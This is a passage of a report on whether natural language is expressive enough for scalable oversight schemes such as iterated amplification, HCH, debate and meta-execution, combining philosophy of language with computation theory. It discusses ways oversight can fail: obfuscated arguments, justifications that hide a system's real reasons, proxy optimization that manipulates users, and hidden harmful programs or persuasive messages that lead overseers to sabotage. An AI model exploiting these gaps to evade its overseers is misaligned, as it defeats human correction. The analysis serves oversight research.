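# Is natural language universal enough for human oversight by amplification?

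## What amplification schemes ask of natural language

Amplification schemes are proposed methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. When a person cannot directly judge a hard piece of work, they split the evaluation into smaller questions, give those to AI helpers, and combine the answers into a verdict. The next system is trained on that verdict. The best-known scheme is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano published in 2018 while at OpenAI. In debate, a closely related scheme, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

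In all of these schemes, people and machines exchange questions, answers and intermediate results in words. The schemes therefore assume that any reasoning that matters to the outcome can be expressed in short pieces of text, where a person can check it. If this assumption is false, some of what a capable system does will go unsupervised, however many helpers the supervisor has.

### Work that nobody can grade

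Training a machine-learning system requires a signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go. A person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or understand enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Feedback from the economy's actual performance takes years to arrive. Developers often use a proxy instead, such as user satisfaction ratings, but a system that optimizes hard for such a proxy may learn to manipulate the users.

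The same trouble arises with a single output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, gives the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. It also describes an AI that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines that a lawyer could quickly judge.

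The contract is an easy example because its flaw fits into a few lines that are already in English. A flaw in a Go move has neither property. Much of the disagreement about amplification is about which of the two cases is more typical of the work that advanced systems will do.

### Iterated amplification, step by step

The procedure starts with a human, H, and a learning agent, A₀, whose answers are random at first. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. The agent answers the subquestion, and H writes another. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers the original question. H and the copies of the agent together form the amplified group, Amplify(H, A₀), which is slow but should do somewhat better than the agent alone.

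In the next step, distillation, the developers train a new agent, A₁, to produce in one quick step the answers that the slow group produces. A₁ then becomes H's helper, and the cycle repeats, with Aₙ₊₁ trained on the answers from Amplify(H, Aₙ). Early on, the helper returns nonsense, so H can answer only easy questions, unaided. The agent learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, and the process continues with progressively harder questions.

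In the ideal case, the group that the agent imitates grows exponentially. Suppose H consults two copies of the agent per question, the starting agent contributes nothing, and every distillation is perfect. Then Aₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is one person after the first round, three after the second, and 1,023 after the tenth.

H implicitly defines what counts as a good answer by how H splits questions and weighs the replies, because this loop has no outside score. In Christiano and colleagues' example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, H asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost divides further into construction, maintenance and the effect on the landscape, and somebody must decide how to trade costs now against costs much later. The hope is that the agent learns these value judgements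 along with the skill.

They say the method depends on the assumption that a human can coordinate several copies of the agent to do better than one copy. They deliberately require only a small improvement. If ten agents together do only "10% better" than one, the group still gives a useful training signal. They also point to human organisations, which often outperform any individual member. That is a fair argument, though colleagues share offices, apprenticeships and years of common experience, and copies that exchange short texts do not.

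Christiano and colleagues' experiments leave open whether natural language is universal enough. They trained agents on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Amplification solved all five with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, the human's role in the scheme, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. These results are evidence that the training loop is stable, but they provide none about language, because H was a hand-written algorithm and the questions were strings of symbols. OpenAI wrote in its post on the work that the team had not yet used an actual human because doing so "introduces complications". Christiano and colleagues also say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

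After distillation, the trained agent does not keep the decomposition. It may solve the task quite differently, with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, since working piece by piece can be much less efficient. The words used in the decomposition therefore shape the agent's training signal but need not describe how the agent thinks once trained.

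Christiano's wider plan uses interrogation to try to close this gap. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, compares the overseer (the human, or the human with AI helpers, who judges the system in training) to a tax auditor. The overseer asks the agent at random intervals why it acted as it did, to any level of detail, and punishes answers that look subversive. The FAQ acknowledges that the answers aren't guaranteed to match the agent's cognition, but argues that honest answers are probably the easiest way to earn reward. It also calls producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary cognition a major open problem in the agenda.

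### HCH, factored cognition and debate

If distillation lost nothing and the cycle ran forever, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". For example, a man named Hugh might have a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who consults further copies, down an endless tree. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, which training would reach only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Nobody will build HCH, but it is useful because we have no reason to expect an agent trained purely to imitate the amplified group to do anything that HCH cannot do even in principle.

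HCH has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, each Hugh sees only the question he is given and the answers to the subquestions he asks. In the strong form, the copies can also talk to one another directly and keep notes in a shared external memory. If Hugh knows no calculus and has to design a rocket, he is unlikely to succeed in the weak form, because each branch of the tree passes on only its reply and the rest of its work is lost. In the strong form, the copies can write a textbook for later copies to consult. In both forms, each Hugh learns from the others only by reading what they write.

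Hubinger raises the worry that trees of people may be unable to replicate "intuitive flashes of insight". If hard problems need such flashes, a system trained to imitate the tree will fall short of one trained in some other way.

Amplification schemes build on the general idea of factored cognition, which is solving a task through small, self-contained subtasks, each done by someone who sees little else. Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H never reads the whole document, but looks at small parts and asks questions that depend on smaller and smaller parts, until only isolated facts remain. They write that this is "hopefully" possible. A worker at the bottom of this tree of questions has only the wording of the subquestion and the passages it points to, so anything the questioner knew but didn't write down is lost.

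In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI argue for opposed answers and a human judge picks the winner. Unlike the independent copies that answer subquestions in amplification, each debater has a stake in the outcome. The judge is protected because a debater gains by exposing its opponent's lies. The debaters choose which point to contest next, so the judge follows only one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments.

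A theorem shows that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of work can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that need limited memory but may take a very long time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes two later refinements: "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which prover and verifier both run in polynomial time, and "prover-estimator" debate, in which the recursion stays sound under certain conditions. These theorems assume ideal judges who never misread a sentence. For real judges, Shah and colleagues say that avoiding getting caught in a lie must be harder than refuting one, and they regard it as unsettled whether this is so.

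### A small task in full

Christiano's most explicit account of reasoning by short texts is a procedure called meta-execution. Agents exchange messages, which are texts that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent sees only a few messages at a time. It can open a pointer, create a new agent, send a message and see the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. It can also pass a pointer along without opening it. Nobody can alter a message once it exists. Each operation uses up some of a fixed budget, and an agent with no budget left must reply at once.

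Suppose the task is to find the smallest element in a list of the numbers 7, 3 and 5. The list is itself a message, "the list with first element *green* and remaining elements *purple*", where the colours stand for pointers. A third pointer, *blue*, leads to an agent that can compare two things. The steps are as follows.

1. The first agent reads the question, opens the list and sees *green* and *purple*. It opens neither. It creates a second agent and asks it for the smallest element of *purple* according to *blue*.
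2. The second agent opens *purple* and finds a first element, *yellow*, and a remainder, *grey*. It asks a third agent the same question about *grey*.
3. The third agent finds a list with a single element, *orange*, and replies "*orange*".
4. The second agent asks *blue* which of *yellow* and *orange* is larger. The reply is *orange* (5 against 3), so it reports *yellow* to the first agent.
5. The first agent asks *blue* about *green* and *yellow*, hears that *green* is larger (7 against 3), and gives *yellow* as the answer.

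None of the three agents saw a number. Given a large enough budget, the same few sentences would work for a list of a million elements, and a tree of messages can represent an object of any size. The procedure is attractive because no agent has to process the whole problem at once, and a person could check any single step in seconds.

We can find the smallest element of a list by dividing the task because everybody knows in advance that this element is either the first one or the smallest of the rest. People who translate a sentence or recognise a face have no comparable rule to pass on with each subtask. At some point they may have to stop dividing the task and rely on an unexplained regularity, such as one phrase usually going with another.

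### How wide "language" is

Christiano uses "language" to mean more than ordinary prose. In *Towards formalizing universality* he asks the reader to fix a language for questions and answers, and suggests "English with arbitrarily big compound terms". A single term might have a definition as long as an encyclopedia, built out of other terms with long definitions of their own. Pointers in meta-execution work in much the same way, since a worker can use the pointer *purple* in a sentence without knowing what it contains.

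This makes the position harder to refute than it looks. Someone who shows that no paragraph, or even book, could convey a concept has shown only that the term for it is big. Christiano also allows that some questions may be impossible to articulate in the language, provided that they have consequences that can be articulated and used to infer something about the answerer's beliefs. But if a term is too big for anyone to take in, a person checking a sentence that contains it has to trust other people's work on the parts.

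The essay opens with the question, "are there kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can’t understand?" He then replaces it with a formal condition, ascription universality, which requires an overseer to be better informed than any computation it oversees, up to a set complexity. He also notes that a human restricted to small inputs (an impoverished overseer) loses the know-how that works only on large ones.

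### Four claims in one

The question combines several claims, and evidence that bears on one often has no bearing on another. To sort the evidence, this report divides the question into four claims. The division is new here, not Christiano's, and the names of the claims are not established terms in the literature.

*Expressibility* is the claim that every needed thought or reasoning step can be stated in words. An editor reading a translation into her native language may know that one sentence is wrong but be unable to say why. For her other corrections she cites rules of grammar, which are brief, easy to look up and really are her reasons, but she cannot write down the step that decided this sentence. For a computer program, expressibility is almost trivially true in a thin sense, since someone could print out each multiplication in English. Readers would learn little from the printout,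 but that is an objection to the next two claims.

A person must also be able to verify each stated step from a short text (*checkability*). The standard example of failure is the obfuscated argument in debate. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Shah and colleagues explain that the opponent can then only guess, and so cannot show the judge where the error lies. This can happen even when the whole argument is written out in a fairly short text and no reasoning is hidden.

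*Efficiency* means that the worded version takes little more work than the original reasoning. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions a second and prints one plain sentence about each. The sentences leave nothing out, they report what the program did, and a beginner can check any of them. At five seconds a sentence, a person would need more than a year and a half to read the output from one second of search. Distillation reduces this problem because a fast agent learns to skip most of the tree, and Christiano and colleagues can fairly say that an inefficient decomposition is good enough for training. But somebody still has to produce good answers for the agent to learn from.

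The remaining claim is *access*, which means that the reasoning a system actually uses can be put into words, and not only some other route to the same answer. Suppose a manager hires a friend's son because of the friendship, but writes a memo that justifies the choice by his qualifications. The memo is short, a colleague can confirm every line of it, and the son may even be the best candidate. But the colleague can't use the memo to predict what the manager will do next time, when the friend's son is a bad choice. A justification like this may be enough for an overseer who wants only a correct answer today. An overseer who wants to know whether a system is safe to trust with cases that nobody will check also needs access. Distillation threatens this claim most, because the agent doesn't have to keep using the reasoning that produced its training signal.

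Some of the four claims can also hold when expressibility and access are both false. A system might reason in ways that no one can express and still produce, for every answer, a short proof that anyone can verify. For many purposes, it would then hardly matter that expressibility and access were false.

### Where the schemes stood in 2025

Researchers now tend to group these schemes under "scalable" or "amplified" oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the proposed protocols, alongside self-critique, reward modelling and several improved versions of debate. Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan makes amplified oversight the starting point of its defence against misaligned systems. In it, Shah and colleagues set the demanding goal that human feedback on a given output should be as good as if the human understood *all* of the system's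 reasons for it and had unlimited ability to reflect. Taken literally, this requires access to the system's actual reasons, because other good reasons for the same output would not meet the goal.

The DeepMind researchers intend to work mostly on debate. Its theory lets them study some aspects of oversight before superhuman systems exist, and language models now make experiments possible. They give iterated amplification a few sentences in the plan, noting that the human at first has to combine the answers. They contrast their approach with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which centred on automating alignment research. DeepMind treats automation as a way to speed up the work, not as its main aim.

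*Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025) reported that nobody had yet evaluated iterated amplification on realistic tasks, seven years after the original paper. Debate had produced positive results when the AI knew something that the judge did not. When experimenters removed that difference in knowledge, judges gained little, and extra rounds of argument brought no further improvement. This pattern is somewhat awkward for anyone who relies on the language assumption, because the schemes are meant to help judges who have the facts but cannot follow the reasoning, which is harder than passing a missing fact to a judge who can reason perfectly well.

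In a short passage of DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a system's reasons for an action may be "non-verbalisable". Such reasons may come from statistical correlations in a large dataset, or from concepts that are learned through experience and have no compact description in natural language. Shah and colleagues write that oversight methods should be able to take these reasons into account even when no one can make them explicit, but the passage gives no method for doing so.

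## Philosophical arguments that everything thinkable can or cannot be said

Philosophers were arguing about reasons that nobody can verbalise long before anyone planned to supervise machines by questioning them. Their debate is mostly about whether thoughts can be put into words, and very little of it deals with whether a reader could check a thought once it was written down or how long the text would have to be.

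The two sides often mean different things by "can be said." In 1600, no English speaker had the vocabulary to say that protons contain quarks, but it is easy to say in English extended with the words physicists added later. Some extensions, though, would be useless to people. Suppose a lexicographer adds a word for any object that meets all of a trillion listed conditions, with no pattern to them. The word has an exact definition, and sentences containing it are true or false, but nobody could read the definition in a lifetime. The question could therefore be whether a thought can be said in today's vocabulary, in an extended language, or in a language people can learn. An argument that it cannot be said in one of these may not show that it cannot be said in the others.

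### Effability and the principle of expressibility

In the 1970s, the American philosopher of language Jerrold Katz defended effability, the boldest form of the view that everything thinkable can be said. He held that every natural language has a sentence that expresses each thought. If he was right, exact translation between any two natural languages is always possible, since both have a sentence for the same thought.

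Katz counted recursion among the features that give languages this power. A speaker can apply the rules of grammar again to their own results, turning "the man who owns the dog" into "the woman who married the man who owns the dog", and so on without limit. Recursion gives a language infinitely many sentences, but it doesn't follow that there is one for every thought, because an infinite set can still leave things out. The set of even numbers, for example, is infinite but contains no odd numbers.

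People often can't find words for what they think. Katz attributed this to speakers failing to use the full capacity of their language. He may be right, but amplification depends on the sentences people actually find, so his thesis is of limited use for it.

*Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a blog post that defends effability, concedes that nobody can prove it, but adds that a single counterexample would refute it and that nobody has yet produced one. However, as Hofweber (2006) points out in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, we can't give an example in English of a property that English can't express, because the example would have to express it. We should therefore expect to find no counterexamples in English whether the thesis is true or false.

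Comparing languages is a fairer test, since a speaker of one language might state something that another language has no sentence for. Linguists have proposed several such cases. *Philosophy and Translatability*, a dissertation on the dispute, finds that they have severe consequences for Katz's exact principle, but that the data are hard to interpret, so a slightly weaker principle might survive.

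Turkish illustrates a difficulty for an exact principle. A Turkish speaker who says *Ali gelmiş* states that Ali came, and the verb's ending marks that she didn't witness it. An English speaker can add "I didn't see it myself", but that is a second assertion, which the Turkish speaker didn't make. Whether the two have expressed the same thought depends on how finely we distinguish thoughts. The difference hardly matters for supervision, because both listeners learn that Ali came and that the evidence is indirect.

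John Searle's principle of expressibility, from *Speech Acts* (1969), holds that "whatever can be meant can be said". Searle took this to be true simply because of what language is. He granted that an existing language may lack the means to say something, but thought speakers can in principle enrich it with new terms or other devices, so missing words don't refute the principle. But the possibility of adding a word isn't enough. Someone has to explain the word to people who don't yet have the concept, and the principle doesn't establish whether that will work.

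There is also a gap between what people mean and what they think. Fraissler, who examines the principle at length in a thesis, reads it as saying that whatever can be thought can be said, and Hofweber reads it in the same way. Searle's own wording is narrower. Recall the editor who knows that a translated sentence is wrong but can't say why. She isn't trying to convey a reason and failing, because she has no reason in mind to convey. Searle could be right about everything that she means, and the step that decided her judgement would still be missing from the page. (How common such wordless steps are is a matter for psychology.)

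*Can we say what we mean?* (2009) uses another of Searle's ideas to argue against him. In later work Searle stressed the Background, the know-how that people need to understand a sentence but that the sentence doesn't state. We know that cutting the grass and cutting a cake are different jobs, although "cut" has the same meaning in both phrases. A cautious speaker could specify the tool and the direction of the blade, but a listener would need further know-how to understand the longer sentence. People who grew up in similar surroundings seldom notice that they rely on this know-how. It would matter more between a person and a machine, since neither could be sure what the other was taking for granted.

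Some philosophers go much further and hold that no sentence fully captures a proposition, even after we resolve every ambiguity and settle what words like "this" and "here" refer to. This seems to imply that nobody can fully say what they think. *You can say what you think* rejects this conclusion by denying that our thoughts are complete propositions. That seems right for many everyday thoughts. Someone who says "the shop is near" doesn't specify a distance in metres, but she probably didn't have one in mind either.

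### Tarski's universal language and the liar

In his 1933 monograph on truth, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski called everyday language universal. He meant that if people can speak meaningfully about something, they can speak about it in everyday language. That includes the language itself, since English speakers can name any English sentence by putting it in quotation marks and can call it true or false.

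Tarski thought that this freedom led to contradiction. He starts from the idea that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and that the same pattern should hold for every sentence. The derivation in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944), slightly simplified, runs as follows.

1. Let *s* be a name for the sentence "*s* is not true".
2. By the pattern for snow, the sentence "*s* is not true" is true if and only if *s* is not true.
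3. But that sentence is *s*. So *s* is true if and only if *s* is not true.

This is the liar paradox. Tarski traced it to the assumptions that ordinary logic holds and that the language is "semantically closed", meaning it has names for its own sentences and a word for their truth. He kept the logic and gave up closed languages. In his solution, we define truth for one language in a second, richer language (a metalanguage), truth for the second in a third, and so on without end.

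By 1944 he was rather reluctant to support universality. He wrote that everyday language has no exactly specified structure, so we can't strictly ask whether it is consistent. We can only guess that a precise language closely resembling it would be inconsistent. He also said it was not clear to him why some people think all "genuine" languages are mutually translatable.

The paradox doesn't give us a truth that English speakers can't state. Hofweber makes this point about a closely related argument. If the speakers of a language can't say which of its predicates apply to what, they can't express the property of being a predicate that doesn't apply to itself. In English we can express that property, but we get a paradox when we ask whether the phrase "does not apply to itself" applies to itself. So either a language can't express this property or its speakers face paradoxes.

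This is a small problem for an overseer. No machine can correctly answer the grammatical yes-or-no question "Will you answer no to this question?", so failing to do so is not evidence about a machine's honesty. An overseer who avoids such self-referential questions can still ask about the world, then whether the answers were true, and then how the machine checked them. Tarski likewise thought science could give up closed languages without losing anything essential.

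### More truths than sentences

Another argument against universality uses only some arithmetic of infinite sets. A written sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite stock, so we can list all sentences by length, and alphabetically within each length. Each sentence then has a numbered place on the list, which means the set of sentences is countable.

The real numbers, which include all the endless decimals without a pattern, are not countable. Georg Cantor's proof starts with any list of real numbers. Using only the digits 4 and 5, we can write a decimal that differs from the first number in the first decimal place, from the second number in the second place, and so on. This decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete. For each real number *r*, there is the truth that *r* is a real number, and different numbers give different truths. There are more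 such truths than sentences, so most of them have no sentence of their own.

Adding new words, whether a million or one for every whole number, doesn't help, because the sentences can still be put in a list. The same goes for Christiano's compound terms with encyclopedia-length definitions, as long as each definition is finite. So the argument works against all three standards, and is much more general than the observation that English once lacked the word "quark".

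The usual reply is that one sentence can express many propositions. "I'll have another one of those" means different things in a bakery and a bar. Hofweber develops this into a theory by distinguishing three senses in which speakers can express a property. Ancient Greek had no phrase for "tasting better than Diet Pepsi", so the language alone could not express the property. Its speakers never encountered a can of Diet Pepsi, so they couldn't in fact have expressed it by pointing either. But if one of them *had* been standing in front of a can, "tasting better than this" would have expressed it. Hofweber calls this last sense "loosely speaker expressible", and he lets "this" stand for any object, even one that no speaker could ever pick out. So for every real number, "greater than this" can express the property of being greater than that number.

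In the later paper *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber (2017) initially grants that context doesn't seem much help in referring to real numbers, and it is hard to see how it could be. Pointing at a ruler, for example, picks out a range of lengths rather than one exact real number. Hofweber's reply works only if we count as sayable a great deal that nobody will ever be in a position to say. This may be acceptable in a theory of what talk about properties amounts to, although Schindler (2021), in *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, raises a problem for Hofweber's account of inexpressible properties. But it doesn't help someone who has to write the sentence down.

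Overseers of digital computers don't need the reply. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, and a string of *n* digits can name any one of them. If the computer works with a real number, it stores either an approximation or a rule for calculating the digits, and both are finite strings. The computer therefore can't represent the truths that our sentences can't express. The cardinality argument comes closer to a proof than any other argument in this debate, but it doesn't show that a digital machine could think anything we can't say.

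Length is a more serious obstacle. Hofweber's example is the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are some 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. Nobody could state this fact in full, though each part is easy to state and a person with unlimited time could finish. Hofweber calls such facts *de facto* ineffable and sets them aside as uninteresting, which is reasonable in metaphysics but not in oversight.

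Still, the sand is an easy case for amplification. Each worker in a tree could take one pair of grains, and finding the shortest distance is the same task as finding the smallest element of a list. A long truth would be much harder to handle if its parts were uninformative until a reader had all of them in mind at once.

### Minds with a fixed structure

Some arguments for unsayable truths don't depend on how many sentences there are. In his most vivid one, Hofweber compares humans with honeybees. A bee can represent where the nectar is, but it can't represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine beings as far beyond us as we are beyond the bee, who could list facts that no human can represent. Those facts would be there whether or not such beings existed.

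He also argues from evolution that we have no reason to expect human minds to be able to represent everything there is. They developed to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, some edible and some dangerous. If they could represent everything, what people can think would exactly match what is the case, and that odd coincidence would need explaining.

Hofweber suspects that any gap in what we can think would come from the structure of our thoughts rather than from a shortage of names. If an alien told us its name for an object we had never come across, we could use that name, much as we talk about Socrates without having met him. Structure is different. We describe much of the world by saying that an object has a property, but "the bridge fell because the bolt had rusted" has another form, in which "because" joins two whole sentences. We happen to have "because", but we may lack other forms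 of thought that are needed to describe reality.

This gives Hofweber what he calls the incommunicability test for truths that are beyond us in principle. If a creature that grasps a truth and has mastered our language still can't communicate it to us, however hard it tries, the limit is in our minds.

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that a mind with a built-in design can consider only some of the possible hypotheses. He had argued earlier, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), that people learn a new concept by guessing what a word applies to and testing the guess. On his account, a learner must frame the guess in concepts she already has, so new words may save her time but never let her think something she couldn't think before. If Fodor was right, the words added to Searle's enriched languages are only useful abbreviations.

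Colin McGinn calls this kind of limit cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he says a mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. His main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We know our experiences through introspection and the brain through perception, but neither acquaints us with both, and he saw no third way to reach the link between them. Hofweber notes that it is unclear whether McGinn means that we can't represent this link or only that we can't understand it.

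How much weight should we give to all this? The bee is a poor model in one respect. As Hofweber himself allows, a bee may not have thoughts in our sense at all, and it certainly can't describe its own ignorance or ask for a definition. Getting a general-purpose language may be a threshold, after which further improvements are mostly in speed and memory. The analogy simply assumes that there is no such threshold. (Whether there is one is partly a question about computation.)

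The history of physics also suggests that whatever built-in limits we have are wide. Human brains did not change much between 1600 and the 1960s, when physicists introduced quarks. Hofweber suggests that the word "quark" could have got its meaning either from the theory of quarks or by referring to the kind of thing that causes certain readings on an instrument. In both cases, people reached the new concept with older words and some new equipment. This is a success for extended and learnable languages, though a sceptic will point out that we would never hear about concepts that nobody reached.

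### Why nobody seems to run into the unsayable

If there are truths beyond our grasp, it is strange that scientists never seem to encounter them. They often fail to find an answer, but they don't report finding one that no sentence could state. Hofweber explains this with an analogy from algebra. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so a person who knew only these numbers and operations would never come across ½ or any of the infinitely many other fractions between 0 and 1, and would reasonably conclude that all numbers were whole.

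Hofweber suggests that human thought may be closed in the same way. When we can describe an event, we can generally describe its cause, and when we can state a fact, we can state what explains it. Anything we can't describe or state would stay hidden from us. This wouldn't matter for ordinary questions, such as why the sky is blue. He thinks we should be modest only about claims concerning the whole of reality, such as that everything is material.

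If this holds for machines, it helps oversight, because an overseer can usually describe what a machine did, and somebody should then be able to state why. But Hofweber's evidence comes from the track record of human inquiry, and people have had no practice explaining events caused by a mind with more concepts than their own. Suppose such a mind buys a large block of shares. We can easily describe the purchase, but its cause includes a thought that we can't describe. We could still explain the purchase in terms of voltages in a chip, perhaps even completely, but that explanation would be of little use to an overseer, as would a printout of every multiplication the machine performed.

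The algebra also gives some reason for encouragement. If we start with ½ as well as the whole numbers, we can add, subtract and multiply to get 1½, ¼ and every other fraction whose denominator is a power of two, though we can never get ⅓. Similarly, one concept from outside could make many others expressible, but not all of them.

Hofweber himself does not believe in unsayable facts. He thinks that "Anna believes everything Tom says" sums up a series of sentences in our own language, such as "if Tom says that it is raining, Anna believes that it is raining", rather than describing a collection of objects called propositions. Likewise, "everything can be said" sums up claims such as "we can say that it is raining", each of which is obviously true. On this view, aliens could have better technology than ours, but they could not know any fact that our language is unable to express.

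He knows that this looks like a trick, and he defends it at length, though he calls the case for it good but inconclusive. Even if he is right, his conclusion doesn't help with supervision. It implies that a machine state with no possible translation into English has no content that we are missing. Such a state could still determine what the machine does next, and the people affected wouldn't know.

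### The language an overseer needs

Requiring a thought to be expressible in today's vocabulary is too strict a standard. If an overseer lacks a word, someone can define it for her, as the Diet Pepsi and quark examples show. But allowing any extension of the language is too lax. Hofweber notices that if aliens may give us names for objects, they could also give us a name for a truth, say *P*, and we could then announce that *P* is true. We would have stated something equivalent to that truth without understanding it. He considers this too shallow a way to express a truth, so he rules out names for propositions. In meta-execution, though, a worker can use a pointer to say that a message is true without ever having opened it. This is harmless as long as another worker opens the message and understands it.

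So an overseer needs a language that people can learn in the time they have. A student needs years to learn enough physics to judge a claim about quarks, but a worker in an amplification tree may have only a few minutes. Even the textbooks of strong HCH help her only if she can read them in that time. Oversight is therefore limited to what one worker can learn in one sitting, unless several workers can each learn a part and combine their verdicts without any of them understanding the whole.

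But the overseer doesn't need every truth. She can ask "Will anyone die if we carry out this plan?" in today's English, and the answer is yes or no, whatever concepts the machine used to reach it. The arguments about fixed minds are therefore a bigger problem if she wants the machine's reasons than if she only wants correct answers. They are also the only arguments here that cast doubt on learnable language in a way that matters for digital machines. However, they rest on an analogy with bees, a general point about evolution and Fodor's disputed account of learning, and none of them establishes where the limit is.

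Hofweber had to imagine an alien for his incommunicability test. A machine that speaks fluent English and has a skill people lack is a fair substitute, and researchers can ask it to teach them. If they learn the skill and can explain why the machine's method works, that piece of knowledge was communicable. If they fail, we learn much less, because the machine may have taught badly or the lessons may have been too short.

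## What computation theory shows about reasoning by short messages

The comparison of people with honeybees left open whether a general-purpose language is a threshold after which minds differ mostly in speed and memory. Computers have such a threshold. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any algorithm if it has enough time and memory. Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can do everything this machine can. A group of people who exchange short messages is Turing complete, even if each person has hardly any skill.

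This makes simulation cheap in principle, though it doesn't follow that anybody in the group understands what the group is doing.

### A Turing machine made of messages

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each. It looks at one cell at a time and is always in one of a few internal states. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number can start at the rightmost digit, in a state called "carry", and follow two rules:

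- If the digit is 1, write 0, move left and stay in "carry".
- If the digit is 0 or the cell is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the next 0 to a 1. This leaves 1100 (twelve).

Workers in meta-execution, Christiano's procedure with short texts and pointers, can refer to the whole tape using two pointers. The first worker receives the message "The state is carry, the digit is 1, the tape to the left is *green* and the tape to the right is *blue*". He looks up the rule and writes a new message, *red*, which reads "a 0, followed by *blue*". Then he opens *green* and finds "a 1, followed by *yellow*". He tells a second worker that the state is carry, the digit is 1, the left side is *yellow* and the right side is *red*. The second worker does the same, and the third finds a 0, changes it to a 1 and reports the finished tape.

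Each worker reads only a few short texts, however long the tape is, and the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of steps. A single table of rules is enough for every program, because Turing showed that one machine can imitate any other machine whose description is on its tape. With enough time, workers who share a page of rules could run a chess program, or even the neural network they are supposed to oversee.

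This generality also creates a security problem. Short messages are meant partly to protect workers from manipulation, since no worker reads a long, clever argument as a whole. But a group that can run any program can also run a harmful one hidden in the question. Attackers exploit a similar weakness in ordinary software through return-oriented programming, in which they chain together fragments of the program's existing code instead of adding their own. Workers who each see only one fragment of a harmful program would find it hard to notice anything wrong.

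### Human transistors

Critics object that workers who follow such rules are only "human transistors". The workers can add one to eleven without knowing that they are doing so, just as a transistor in a phone works the same way whether the phone is playing music or sending an email.

The objection is most serious for skills that people have but can't explain. A good assistant spots ambiguity in a request by considering the whole request and what she knows about the person who made it. Workers who see only fragments can't use this skill. They could be trained to find ambiguities by following small explicit steps, but those steps would in effect be an algorithm, which a computer could run faster. Having people carry out the algorithm by hand wouldn't make it safer, because an algorithm can be dangerous even if every step is harmless.

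Christiano has two replies. The one he considers more important is that amplification can make an exponentially slow algorithm competitive. Suppose the task is to find a sequence of 40 yes-or-no choices that meets some condition. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences, far too many to try. But the group can start with the 32 possible sequences of five choices and train an agent on the results. If the agent learns which beginnings never lead to a solution, the group can use it to search sequences of ten choices, and so on. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned in much the same way. It searched a small part of the tree of possible moves, trained a network to predict the result, and used that network in the next search.

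He also replies that even a person given very little information can do much more than hand-written code. For example, a worker told in one line that two friends have quarrelled can guess whether "I'm fine" is sincere, although nobody has written down the rule for this.

The argument about slow algorithms seems right about efficiency, but it doesn't cover understanding, because distilling an algorithm that nobody understands only makes it faster. Christiano accepts that developers with a suitable explicit algorithm wouldn't need a human in the loop. The argument about human judgement is a more direct reply to the objection, but its strength depends on how much each worker sees, since a worker who sees only one digit and the word "carry" can't use what he knows about concepts such as friendship.

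Christiano gives a harder case in *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy works for only one day. Perhaps no copy could learn enough in a day to understand the theory. The group would then have to write correct sentences about it with the understanding spread over many copies. This is possible in principle by simulation, since the copies could execute a program that writes textbooks, but somebody would have to supply the program. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem", and he thinks the most interesting obstacle for researchers to study is concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy.

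### Measuring how simple a question is

Christiano uses safety to decide how small questions should be when workers do more than follow a rule table. He worries that some messages could act as attacks, such as a clever argument that persuades a worker to sabotage the group. He hopes that any successful attack must be fairly complex, and that the group can break every question into pieces too simple to contain one.

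To define complexity, he imagines picking a question at random by a mixture of methods, such as typing random characters or asking about an event in his life. Half of the time, he uses a special method in which he first picks a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the whole process produces the question Q, then its complexity is

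k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

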